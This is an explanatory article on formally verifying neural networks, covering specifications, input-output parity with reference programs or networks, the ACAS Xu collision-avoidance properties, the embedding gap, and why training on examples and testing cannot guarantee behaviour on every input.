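# Mathematical provability and input-output parity for neural networks: what can be guaranteed, and why it is hard

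## What do provability and input-output parity mean for a neural network?

Researchers in neural network verification, a branch of computer science, try to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. Their methods come from formal verification, the older practice of proving theorems about programs and circuits. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces that practice to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, who proved that a short program for computing factorials always halts and returns the factorial of its input. Turing had a mathematical definition of the right answer and a list of instructions that somebody had written to produce it, both of which are usually missing for a neural network.

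A second goal is to show, without proving that a network is right, that its outputs match those of something already trusted, such as an older program or a larger network. Input-output parity means that the two agree on every input in a stated domain, either exactly or within a stated tolerance. Because this claim covers every input, it also calls for a proof.

### A function with learned numbers in it

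A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. The numbers pass through layers. A layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers (the weights), adds some constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear step to each result. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

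The most common nonlinear step in the networks that researchers verify is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Without a nonlinear step, a stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula, and there would be little to prove. A network with ReLUs is piecewise linear, and the linear formula that applies to a given input depends on which ReLUs are on (z above 0) and which are off.

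A programmer writes each line of a program to do a job, but a neural network's weights come from training. A training procedure runs the network on examples, computes a numerical score for how well it did, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. The online essay Keep the Future Human suggests calling the result "grown" or "found". Engineers choose the number of layers, the examples and the score, but nobody chooses the individual weights, and no design document explains what any of them is for.

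*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the difference with two small networks. Both have two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and the network computes the larger of its two inputs. One ReLU gives max(x1 − x2, 0), the other two rebuild x2 as ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), and the sum is max(x1, x2). The second network has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and what it computes is much less clear. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93).

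The second network does not approximate the maximum everywhere, though a tester might well conclude that it does, because all three of those outputs lie close to the larger input. For the inputs (−100, −100), all three ReLUs give 0, so the network returns only its final bias, 0.07, while the maximum is −100.

### Properties, counterexamples and verifiers

A proof needs a precise statement to prove. A specification is such a statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and a property is one checkable part of it. Properties of a network f have a standard form:

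for all x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

Here X is a set of inputs and P is a condition on the output. P may also refer to x if the right output depends on the input. The most studied property is local robustness. Take a greyscale image c, with each pixel a number from 0 for black to 1 for white. Let X be the set of all images whose pixels each lie within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel of c, and let P be the condition that the network gives the same label as it gives to c. If the property holds, no change of at most 0.1 per pixel can alter the label. The label may still be wrong, because a network can be locally robust around an image it misclassifies.

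A counterexample is an input in X for which P fails. In a toy example from Albarghouthi, the function adds 1 to its input, X contains every number up to and including 0.1, and P requires a result of at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the property is false. But every input of 0 or less passes, so testing only −5, −1 and 0 would not reveal the failure.

A test runs the network on one input and settles the question for that input, whereas a proof covers every input in X (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). One failed test refutes a property, but passed tests establish it only if they cover every input in X, which occasionally happens. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) compares a binary neural network that has two input variables, each −1 or +1, with a Petri net, a formal model made of places and transitions. The comparison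 covers all four possible inputs, so the result is as good as a proof. But the number of possible inputs doubles with each binary variable added. A standard small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible images. If the inputs are real numbers, there are infinitely many, and a proof has to cover whole sets of them at once.

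Verifiers are programs that try to prove that a property P holds for every input x in a set X. Most search for an x in X that violates P. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it. A verifier may also run out of time or stop without an answer, in which case the result is "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. *FAME* (2026), which uses verifiers to explain networks' decisions, describes how a sound method can be incomplete. The method computes bounds that are guaranteed to contain the network's true values, but these are sometimes too loose to prove a true property, so it answers "unknown". Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone, because a program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound, and one that answered "proved" to everything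 would never miss a true property.

Unsoundness is by far the worse of the two failings, and the scoring in the field's annual competition reflects this. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the true answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, they run the network on the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. No single run could confirm that a property holds, so an unsound "proved" is discovered only when somebody produces an input that violates the property.

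### Parity with what?

A network f has input-output parity with the reference g on X, within a tolerance δ, if f(x) and g(x) differ by at most δ for every x in X. Parity is exact when δ = 0. Parity is a property of the standard form, with g(x) included in the condition P, so everything above about proofs, tests and counterexamples also applies to it.

"Input-output parity" is not a standard term. The nearest established one is functional equivalence, which *Black Boxes, White Noise* (2023) adapts from ordinary code to neural networks. The paper adds that strict equivalence is of limited interest and that correlation between outputs captures similarity better. When engineers speak of "output parity", they usually mean something they have tested. *Faynt* (2026), a paper on agents that play the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, uses the term for a comparison of two implementations of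 the same network on the first 1,200 frames of one recorded game. The raw scores differed by at most 0.00064, and the chosen actions never differed. This is good evidence that the new implementation is faithful, but the test covered only those 1,200 frames. "Verify" can also refer to testing. The *onnx verification* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, describes a "verify" function that compares an exported network with the original on inputs the user supplies.

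Input-output parity is unrelated to the parity function, which returns 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The parity function often appears in machine-learning theory because it is hard for networks to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) calls it a canonical example of a hard target.

What parity is worth depends on the reference, and there are three sorts.

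The most demanding standard of comparison is a written specification, or a program that everyone accepts as correct. A network that matches it is correct, and computer scientists call this property functional correctness. Turing's factorial proof showed this for a program. Albarghouthi considers this standard unrealistic for most deep learning tasks, because nobody can write down the function that maps an image to "cat".

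The reference may instead be another network. Albarghouthi and Bollig both consider an engineer who wants to replace a large network with a smaller, faster one and know that the outputs will stay the same. Requiring agreement on every possible image is too strict, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, so Albarghouthi suggests restricting X to images close to some finite collection of real ones. The engineer must also choose whether the labels must agree or the scores behind them. Either guarantee is relative to the large network, so if that network labels a lorry as a bridge, a perfect replacement will too.

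Finally, the reference may be the same network on other hardware or in another run. Parity is not automatic even then. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) ran the same model files with the same prompts and random seeds on a Mac and on a small RB3 board. One language model gave different answers on 56 of 1,999 questions and another on 224, about one in nine, although the overall scores were close. In repeated runs on a sample of the changed questions, each machine gave consistent answers that still differed from the other's. Outputs can vary even on a single server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in language-model services to the number of requests the server processes together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. This third kind of parity does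 not show that a network is any good, but without it, a proof or test on one machine may not apply to another.

### A network small enough to prove by hand

Parity of the first and strongest kind is possible for a small enough network. Call the following one network A. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. Write z for the difference x1 − x2. Network A has two ReLUs, one of which receives z and the other −z, and its output is their sum:

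A(x1, x2) = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

The specification is that the output should equal |x1 − x2|, the distance between the two inputs. A test of the pair (0.7, 0.2) gives z = 0.5 and an output of 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which is correct. A test of (0.2, 0.7) gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is also correct. Two cases cover all the other pairs.

If z is at least 0, then ReLU(z) = z and ReLU(−z) = 0, so the output is z, which equals |z|.

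If z is negative, then ReLU(z) = 0 and ReLU(−z) = −z, so the output is −z, which is again |z|.

Every pair of inputs falls under one of the two cases, so network A equals |x1 − x2| on the whole domain. This is exact parity with a written specification, with a tolerance of zero. Two lines were enough to cover infinitely many inputs because the proof splits the domain into parts where every ReLU has a fixed setting, so the network reduces to a linear formula in each part.

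The same method works in principle for any ReLU network. Bollig proves that an algorithm can always decide the question when the specification can be expressed in linear arithmetic. But the number of cases grows quickly, because each ReLU can be on or off and n ReLUs therefore allow 2^n combinations. Two ReLUs allow four, though network A needs only two cases because its ReLUs receive the same number with opposite signs and can never both be on. For 20 ReLUs there are about a million combinations, for 300 about 2 × 10^90, and for a million ReLUs a number with 301,030 digits. Many of these combinations cannot occur for any input, but a verifier has to work out which ones. Verifiers are much more efficient than listing every combination, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge in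 practice.

Network A is also untypical because its weights, 1 and −1, were chosen to produce an absolute value. Anyone who knows this can see where to split the proof. A network of the same shape that had learned the task from examples would more likely have weights such as 0.998 and −1.003, and it might return 0.4995 where the answer is 0.5. Exact parity would then be false, so no verifier could prove it. One could hope to prove only parity within some tolerance, and the network's weights do not determine how large that tolerance should be.

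## Where does the specification come from?

Whether 0.4995 is close enough to 0.5 depends on what the number is for, so someone who knows that has to set the tolerance. The rest of the specification has to come from outside the network too. A proof shows only that the network meets its specification, so if the specification is wrong or incomplete, the network can still give wrong outputs.

Sorting is easy to specify. The output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the same items as the input. Any program that meets both conditions on every list sorts correctly. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would also pass, and a sound verifier could prove it correct.

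Nobody knows how to write a formal specification for "the image contains a pedestrian". The input is a grid of pixel brightnesses, so the specification would have to be a formula about brightnesses that is true exactly when a pedestrian is in view. It would have to include people in wheelchairs and people half hidden by a van, and exclude people on posters. Anyone who could write this formula could use it to detect pedestrians and wouldn't need the network. "The system does no harm" is even harder to specify. Engineers often use neural networks because they can't state the rule, so the tasks that networks do are often ones that nobody can specify. Instead of a rule, engineers have labelled examples, which give the right answer only for those images.

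### The ACAS Xu networks

A specification is easier to get when a network replaces an existing program, because the program already defines the answers. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, is an example. It is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tells an aircraft whether to turn, and which way, when another aircraft (the intruder) is nearby. Its designers treated encounters as a decision problem under uncertainty and stored the resulting advice in a large lookup table.

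*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the lookup table needed over 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained a neural network to replace it. To make lookups faster, they later trained an array of 45 networks, which together need less than 3 MB.

The table's input has seven parts. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). The other five go into the selected network: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is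 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

Earlier certification work included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead used a verifier called Reluplex to check ten properties over whole ranges of inputs. The checks took anywhere from seconds to days. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the properties came from the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software, but count nine properties rather than ten.

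| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | As in property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
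| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | Advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | False |
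| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

Written out with its numbers, property 3 concerns every input for which

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees either side of straight ahead),
- the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (within about 2.4 degrees of head-on),
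- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and
- the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

For all these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

This property is precise but weak. It guarantees an alert, but not that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Any of the four turns satisfies it, including one in the worse direction. It also applies very late. The aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same height they will meet in under a second, and even a strong turn would change the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time.

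### What the ten properties leave unsaid

The properties cover very little of the space of possible encounters. That space is roughly the input ranges in property 7, which include distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. By volume, property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of it. Property 4 covers no volume because it fixes the relative heading at zero. Properties 5 to 10 apply to only five of the 45 networks. For the other 40, almost all the coverage comes from properties 1 and 2, which both cover the same 0.02 per cent of the space. These 40 networks could therefore give any output in over 99.9 per cent of the space without violating a property. Volume is a crude measure, though, because a head-on encounter matters more than most.

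Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory at a single moment, and none is about collisions. Whether a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart also depends on how the aircraft move. Other researchers had analysed a table-based controller from the same family to find regions of the input space in which no collision could occur. Katz and colleagues suggest combining that work with theirs but did not do so.

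None of the properties refers to the table either. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network and the table disagreed. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. But even proving all ten properties would not have established parity, because the networks could still disagree with the table on other inputs.

Parity with the table is also hard to define. The table has a finite number of entries, so an engineer could run the networks on all of them and compare the outputs. For inputs between entries, someone must first decide what the table's answer is. Exact agreement may not be desirable there, since Katz and colleagues report that a network, being continuous, sometimes outperforms the table.

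Property 2 failed for a different reason, which was a mistake in the specification. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the behaviour that violated it turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may receive the same advice again even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 is still in use, and in the 2026 competition Ladner and colleagues ran properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including those that the original study had left out. That is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a "violated" result on property 2 is weak evidence about an aircraft's safety.

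### Properties that stand in for correctness

When nobody can write down the right answer, engineers usually write down a property they expect any right answer to have, then try to prove that the network's answers have it.

The simplest property of this sort requires the output to stay within a range. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests networks that predict settings for an electricity grid. When the load changes slightly, the predicted settings must respect the limits on generators, voltages and power lines to within a tolerance. A plain range property excludes absurd answers but doesn't specify the correct one, so a network could satisfy it by returning the same permitted value for every input.

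Monotonicity means that the output moves in a known direction when an input does. Database systems can use networks to estimate how many records a query will return, and a broader query cannot return fewer records than a narrower one. Collins Aerospace has proposed similar properties for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Engineers often know how the answers should relate to one another even when they do not know the answers, and monotonicity expresses that knowledge. It does not guarantee accuracy, since a monotonic estimator can still be ten times too high.

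Fairness properties also compare two inputs. A typical one requires a lending network to make the same decision when only the applicant's sex changes. This is a proxy for the broader claim that the network does not discriminate, but a network could satisfy it by ignoring sex and still rely on an occupation closely correlated with sex.

For a network that flies a drone, engineers may want stability: from any starting state in some region, the drone should settle at its target. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number, rather like an energy. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes V fall at every step, the drone approaches the target, so the verifier only has to prove something about one step:

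for every state x in the region other than the target, V(next state) < V(x).

Stability is a proxy for safe flight, and of all these properties it comes closest to a claim about the world. But the drone's next state depends on its physics, so the property has to include a model of that physics. In the benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the model is another small neural network that approximates a drone's motion in two dimensions. A proof about this model applies to the real drone only as far as the model is accurate.

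Local robustness stands in for something much larger: that the network gives the right label to every image a person would label the same way. Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs that the network will meet in use, but, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, there is usually no mathematical definition of that set. Researchers approximate it with small regions around known examples. These can be very small indeed. One benchmark on indoor robot vision allows the camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre or to rotate by 0.00025 degrees, and any real robot will move its camera much further. CEA-List, in *Verification of neural networks*, complains more generally that the field's benchmarks are biased towards one class of problem and far removed from what industrial users need. (CEA-List is a French research institute that develops verification tools.)

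### When a counterexample is not an error

Local robustness can also be too strict. Some handwritten zeros resemble sixes, and a small change can make one look more like a six than a zero. If the network then changes its answer to six, the verifier reports a violation, although a person might well agree with the network.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label for the altered image. Since no expert could look at thousands of images, they replaced the expert with a panel of other neural networks, nine for handwritten digits and thirteen for small colour photographs. A label counted as acceptable if roughly 30 per cent of the panel chose it.

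They then checked the panel's verdicts by hand for one network of each type. For the digit network, the verifier had found 695 counterexamples, of which the panel classed 48 as false positives. They removed 13 of these and added 44, which brought the total to 79, or about 11 per cent of the counterexamples. The paper gives 12.86 per cent, which does not match its counts. For the photograph network, the corrected total was 35 out of 615, or about 6 per cent.

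The objection is correct, but on this evidence most of the counterexamples were real mistakes. It is probably weaker for photographs, because a photograph is less likely than a digit to fit two labels.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a more lenient property that lets the network give any label the panel accepts for the original image. False positives on the digits fell to about 3 per cent, and the number of images with a proof rose from 294 to 307 for the network they had checked by hand. However, the specification now depends on the outputs of nine other networks, none of which anyone has proved correct.

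### The embedding gap

All these properties are statements about lists of numbers, but the people who need the guarantee want statements about roads, aircraft and sentences. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to link the two kinds of statement in a proof. An embedding function turns meaningful quantities, such as a position in metres, into the normalised vector that a network takes as input, and an unembedding function turns the network's output back into something meaningful. A proof about the whole program has to account for both functions.

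Even a yes-or-no input causes trouble when it is encoded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Verifiers work most easily with continuous ranges, so in practice the property often covers every number from 0 to 1. A verifier may then find a counterexample at 0.97, a value that no real input can have.

Language makes the gap much wider. One competition benchmark starts from the rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is not human when a user asks. The benchmark takes sentences that ask this question, generates variants with the same meaning, and converts each variant into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, it then draws the smallest box that contains all the variants. The property to be proved is that a classifier recognises every point in the box as a case of the question. Most of the points that such a proof covers do not correspond to any sentence, and a new way of asking the question may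 fall outside the box.

With a camera, there is no formula for the step from a street to an array of pixels. That step happens physically, through light and a lens, so a property of the pixels can only approximate a property of the street.

### Specifying the whole system first

Some researchers in formal methods propose specifying the system that contains the network first, then deriving what the network must do. Consider a car with automatic emergency braking, in which a network looks for obstacles in the camera image. Engineers can require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object, which avoids having to define a pedestrian. From this they can work out the network's requirements, such as how early it must report an obstacle. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist would not violate the specification if the car still braked in time.

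The difficulty then lies in modelling everything else, including the brakes, the sensors and other road users. If the model allows other drivers to do anything physically possible, some crash is always possible, so no proof can succeed. If it assumes that they drive sensibly, the proof does not cover drivers who don't.

Daggitt and colleagues carry out the whole procedure for a toy example. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. A sensor measures its distance from the centre line, and a small network takes the current and previous readings and changes the car's sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, provided that the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres.

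Their proof has three steps. The first establishes what any controller must do, regardless of the network's internals. While the car is on the road, it is at most 3 metres from the centre, so readings stay within 3.25 metres. If its sideways drift continued unchanged, its next position would be roughly twice the current reading minus the previous one. The sum of this prediction and the controller's output must be less than 1.25 metres on either side of the centre. This limit leaves just enough room for sensor error and wind. Sensor error can put the prediction wrong by up to 0.75 metres (twice 0.25 for the current reading, plus 0.25 for the previous one) and wind by up to 1 metre, and 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3. The car is therefore still on the road at the next step, and the argument repeats. Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

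The second step translates the requirement into the network's own numbers. The embedding function maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. The requirement turns into two searches, one of which is for inputs x0 and x1, both between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and an output y0 such that

16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75.

A reader can't tell from this line that it concerns a car in the wind, or spot a mistake in it by eye. The paper's specification language, Vehicle, therefore lets an engineer write the requirement in metres, and its compiler translates it. In the third step, a verifier shows that neither search has a solution for the actual network.

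This closes the embedding gap when the embedding is a formula, such as rescaling metres. It does not help with "pedestrian", because the compiler needs an embedding function that somebody can write down. The guarantee also still depends on the assumptions about the wind and the sensor, which no verifier checks.

Most verifiers accept specifications in a much more primitive format than Vehicle. The standard is VNN-LIB, whose first version could refer to only one network at a time and could not define a term for reuse. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Some benchmark designers got around the format's restrictions by altering the networks. The designers of the electricity benchmark could not write trigonometric functions in VNN-LIB, so they built the formulas for the grid's limits into the network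 under test.

CAISAR, another specification language, supports properties that involve several networks, can refer directly to a dataset, and translates one specification for many verifiers. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear operations. It also allows several networks in one specification, so an engineer can now state input-output parity between two networks directly. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version in the new format.

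## Why does training on examples not deliver the specified behaviour?

Ordinary training doesn't use the specification, even when the specification is perfect. Training reduces the loss, which is the network's average error on a finite list of examples. Inputs outside that list don't affect the loss, but parity covers them too.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statistical learning, where the goal is a low average loss over inputs drawn from some distribution, from exact learning, where the goal is a low maximum loss over all inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a network that errs on one input in a billion has an average loss of 0.000000001 and a maximum loss of 1.

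Theory explains why training lowers the average error. If the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as later inputs, a network that does well on enough examples will probably do well on later inputs too. No comparable result covers the maximum error, which is the largest error on any single input.

### Different functions that fit the same examples

A task with 20 yes-or-no variables and a yes-or-no answer has 1,048,576 possible inputs. A thousand different examples fix the answer for a thousand of those inputs and leave 1,047,576 open, so 2^1,047,576 functions fit the examples perfectly. The network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure determine which of these functions it learns. In practice, they make some functions much more likely than others, or networks would never generalise.

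An example from György and colleagues shows that a preference for simple functions isn't always enough to deliver the specified behaviour. The input is 100 bits, read as two 50-bit numbers A and B. One function answers yes when A ≥ B, and the other when A > B. Both are very simple classifiers, since each only compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold. They differ only when A = B, which happens for one random input in 2^50, or about 10^15. A million random examples would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including such an input.

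György and colleagues prove a general version. If two candidate functions disagree on a share p of the inputs, any learning method given fewer than 1/(2p) random examples has at least a one-in-four chance of failing on at least one of the functions. In this case, a method would need over 500 trillion examples to get below that chance of failure on both functions.

Standard training of a fully connected network is not biased towards "≥" over ">". Swapping the two numbers and flipping every label turns "≥" into ">", and the training procedure works the same way on both versions. A method with that bias, such as one that always guessed "≥", would succeed whenever "≥" was right.

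Well-chosen examples can help. For one simple kind of learner, György and colleagues prove that 202 of them are enough to identify any function of this type on 100 bits. But whoever chooses the examples must already know the function, which is realistic when the network replaces an existing program but not when it has to detect pedestrians.

Training can make an exact solution inexact. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Van den Broeck, who started with a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) whose weights solved a logic problem exactly. After further training on correct examples, the transformer could stop solving the problem exactly. The usual loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident, even after all its answers are right, so training keeps changing the weights.

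### What a clean test establishes

Engineers check a trained network by testing it on fresh inputs. If the network is wrong on a share p of inputs, the probability that N independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A million tests without an error give an upper limit of about 3 in a million. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes 3 billion tests without an error. If engineers retrain the network after a failure and run the same tests again, the inputs are no longer fresh and the limit doesn't apply.

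The limit also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. For example, AdderBoard is a public challenge, maintained by Papailiopoulos, to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. Its checking script tests each entry on 10,000 random pairs and 10 edge cases. Passing all the random pairs gives an upper limit of 0.03 per cent on the error rate, which would still allow errors on 3 × 10^16 of the 10^20 possible pairs.

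Those errors could be concentrated in the hardest sums. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, a carry travels through every column. For a random pair, the last column produces a carry with probability 0.45, and each of the other nine has a one-in-ten chance that its digits add up to 9 and pass the carry on. The probability of a carry through all ten columns is 4.5 in 10 billion, so 10,000 random tests would almost certainly miss this case. The edge cases in the script include the longest carries.

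The numbers are far larger for images. A classifier that takes 150,528 eight-bit values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) has 2^1,204,224 possible inputs, a number with 362,508 digits. Even if a million tests were drawn uniformly at random from all these inputs and none failed, there could still be about 10^362,502 failures. Real test sets consist of photographs, which are a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the limit on the error rate applies only to similar photographs. A low error rate on those is enough for many uses, but not when someone may choose the inputs deliberately or when the network will meet conditions that the test set lacked.

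### Failures beside ordinary inputs

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could change the label an accurate classifier gave it. These altered images are now called adversarial examples. A network can therefore score well on a test set and still misclassify images almost identical to those in it.

A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Close to a given image, a network's score is approximately a weighted sum of the input values. Suppose all 150,528 weights have the same size w, some positive and some negative. If each input value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 3.9w. If each value instead moves by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the effects add up to 1,505w, nearly 400 times as much. Random noise almost never produces that combination of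 changes, but anyone who can compute the weights can work it out directly.

Cordeiro and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the problem remained unresolved, and described the main remedy, adversarial training, as a partial solution. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and adds the altered image to the training set. This gives better examples, but only finitely many, whereas local robustness covers every point in a region, so Cordeiro and colleagues call robustness a property that networks cannot learn from data alone. Other methods train networks directly for properties that a verifier can prove.

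### A simple function that training does not find

The failures described so far occur because the examples lack some of the information needed. Abbe and Sandon (2018) prove in *Provable limitations of deep learning* that training can also fail when the examples contain all of it.

Their main example is a variant of the parity function, which returns 1 when its input has an odd number of ones. In this variant, only a randomly chosen subset of the n input bits counts, and the subset is kept secret from the learner. The learner sees random n-bit strings with their correct outputs.

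A small network can represent this function exactly. If s is the number of ones among the chosen bits, one layer of ReLUs can compute

ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − 2ReLU(s − 3) + …

with one term for each chosen bit. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on as s increases. This is a special case of a much broader fact. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, prove that ReLU networks can reproduce essentially any circuit exactly on a digital computer, although their result concerns which weights exist and not whether training finds them.

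An ordinary algorithm can also find the secret subset easily. Each example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, about which bits belong to the subset. Slightly more than n examples are usually enough to solve the equations.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, estimates at each step how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. This works only if some small change brings the network measurably closer to the right function. But any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that computes the parity of the wrong subset of bits, even if the subset is wrong by a single bit, does no better than random guessing.

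Abbe and Sandon measure this with cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For random parities it equals 2^(−n), or about 8 × 10^(−31) for 100 bits. The direction of the next training step therefore depends so little on the secret subset that a tiny amount of noise hides its effect.

The theorem for full gradient descent, which averages over all inputs at every step, has these conditions:

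- the network's size grows at most polynomially with n,
- training takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps,
- the learning rate and the largest derivative allowed are both at most 2^(n/10), and
- each step includes random Gaussian noise with a variance of at least 2^(−n/10).

For large enough n, the trained network then cannot reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(−n/10). With 1,000 bits, noise with a standard deviation as small as about 10^(−15) meets the condition.

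Most real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which processes one example or a small batch at a time. Abbe and Sandon's results for this method assume either that only a limited number of weights change per step and the computer stores them with limited precision, or that there is noise in the starting weights and at each step.

In a small experiment, they also drew 13-by-13 grids with each square black or white at random, and labelled each grid by whether it had an odd or even number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned the labels of its training grids but did no better than guessing on new ones.

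Networks can still learn parity under some conditions. Abbe and Sandon claim that stochastic gradient descent can learn it, given carefully constructed starting weights and enough memory and precision, though they leave the full proof to a later version. Training also succeeds if the secret subset has a fixed small size. Abbe and Sandon do not expect the same difficulty with ordinary images, because simple features offer partial clues. For example, a photograph with a blue pixel in the top corner is more likely to have been taken outdoors.

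Even the choice of random starting weights can decide the outcome. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) studies the parity of all the bits, with no secret subset. If each starting weight in the hidden layer is randomly +1 or −1, a large enough two-layer network gives the right answer on every input after one step of full gradient descent. The probability that this fails shrinks exponentially with the number of bits. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution instead, noisy gradient descent does no better than random guessing in any polynomial number of steps. Training can therefore deliver a guarantee for every input, but that guarantee depends on a detail that most engineers would consider minor.

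### Do trained networks learn exact arithmetic?

Addition has a complete specification and a short algorithm, so it is a good task in which to look for exact learning. A transformer needs very few parameters to represent it. By April 2026, the smallest AdderBoard transformer with hand-set weights had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, and both passed every test. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that has since designed a working version with 5 parameters.

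Large language models make mistakes in addition despite their many parameters. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models 100 random additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so the error rates may be out of date. Without a tool for running code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

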